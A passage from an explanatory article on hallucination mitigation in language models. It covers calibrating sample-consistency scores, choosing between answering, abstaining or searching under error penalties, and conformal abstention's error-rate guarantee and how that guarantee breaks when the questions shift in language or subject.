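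Under open rubrics, the check improved the score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is partly due to the design. When errors carry no penalty, the check picks the better of two answers instead of abstaining, so abstentions can't lower its accuracy. The experiment shows that different grading would favour a different system. It didn't test whether developers who adopted this grading would end up with models that hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold with their questions.

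### Turning agreement into a probability

The rule for answering depends on p, the chance that an answer is right, which a consistency score doesn't measure. If eight of ten samples agree, the model gives that answer about 80% of the time, but the answer's chance of being wrong could be well above or below 20%. In Ding's study of hard science questions, answers with this much agreement were wrong far more than 20% of the time. Semantic entropy can't be used as p either, because it isn't on a scale from 0 to 1.

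The rule needs calibrated scores. Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. A high AUROC doesn't show that scores are calibrated, because halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged.

A developer can calibrate a score by computing it for questions with known answers and counting how often each range of scores goes with a right answer. Suppose 1,000 labelled questions, with ten samples each, give these results:

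| Samples that agree | Questions | Share right | Average points per answer if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 500 | 90% | 0.6 |
| 8 or 9 | 200 | 70% | −0.2 |
| 5 to 7 | 180 | 45% | −1.2 |
| Fewer than 5 | 120 | 15% | −2.4 |

With a penalty of 3, the system should answer only when all ten samples agree. With a penalty of 1, it should also answer when eight or nine agree, since 70% is above the threshold of 50%. With more data, a smooth curve could replace the four groups.

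Even with a calibrated score, a system still has to choose what to do. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, point out that a system can recognise its uncertainty and still give an answer that it should have checked or withheld. Abstaining is one of several options. Suppose the system can run a search that loses it 0.1 points but leads to a right answer 90% of the time. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, searching earns 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 points on average. Answering directly earns more only if p is above 0.875. In this example, the system should answer directly when all ten samples agree and search otherwise.

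### A limit on the error rate

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that samples several answers, has the model judge how similar they are, and abstains if too few match. The method uses labelled questions to set the threshold through conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives a mathematical guarantee limiting error rates without assuming that the scores are well calibrated.

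In a simple version, the developer chooses a limit α on the share of questions that may get a wrong answer. For each possible threshold, a program counts the labelled questions, k out of n, that would get one. It then picks the least strict threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 counts the next question as if its answer were wrong. If that question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the chance of giving it a wrong answer is at most α.

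The limit is on wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. In the example with 1,000 questions, answering only when all ten samples agree gives 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones. This meets a limit of 6%, because 51/1,001 is about 5.1%, but 10% of the answers users see are wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of labelled questions the developer might have drawn, and doesn't apply to any particular answer.

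In this example, the system would have to abstain on everything to meet a 5% error limit, because the 50 wrong answers have the same score as the 450 right ones and no threshold can separate them. The method can guarantee a low error rate even with a weak detector, but only by withholding more answers. If a model often repeats its errors, a consistency check may leave very few answers to release.

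The guarantee also stops holding if the new questions differ from the labelled ones. Suppose a check stops 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones in both English and Urdu. If the model gets 77% of questions right in English, as on the questions about capitals, about 7% of all questions still get a wrong answer despite the check. Because the model gets only 26% right in Urdu, this rises to 22% there, and more than half of the answers users see are wrong. A change of subject or an update to the model could have a similar effect.

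The developer would need a new set of labelled questions in Urdu to restore the guarantee. Sampling and comparing answers requires no outside facts, but setting a threshold with a known error rate does. If the labels are based on ROUGE scores, the limit applies to answers labelled as hallucinations by that method, and some of those labels may be wrong.
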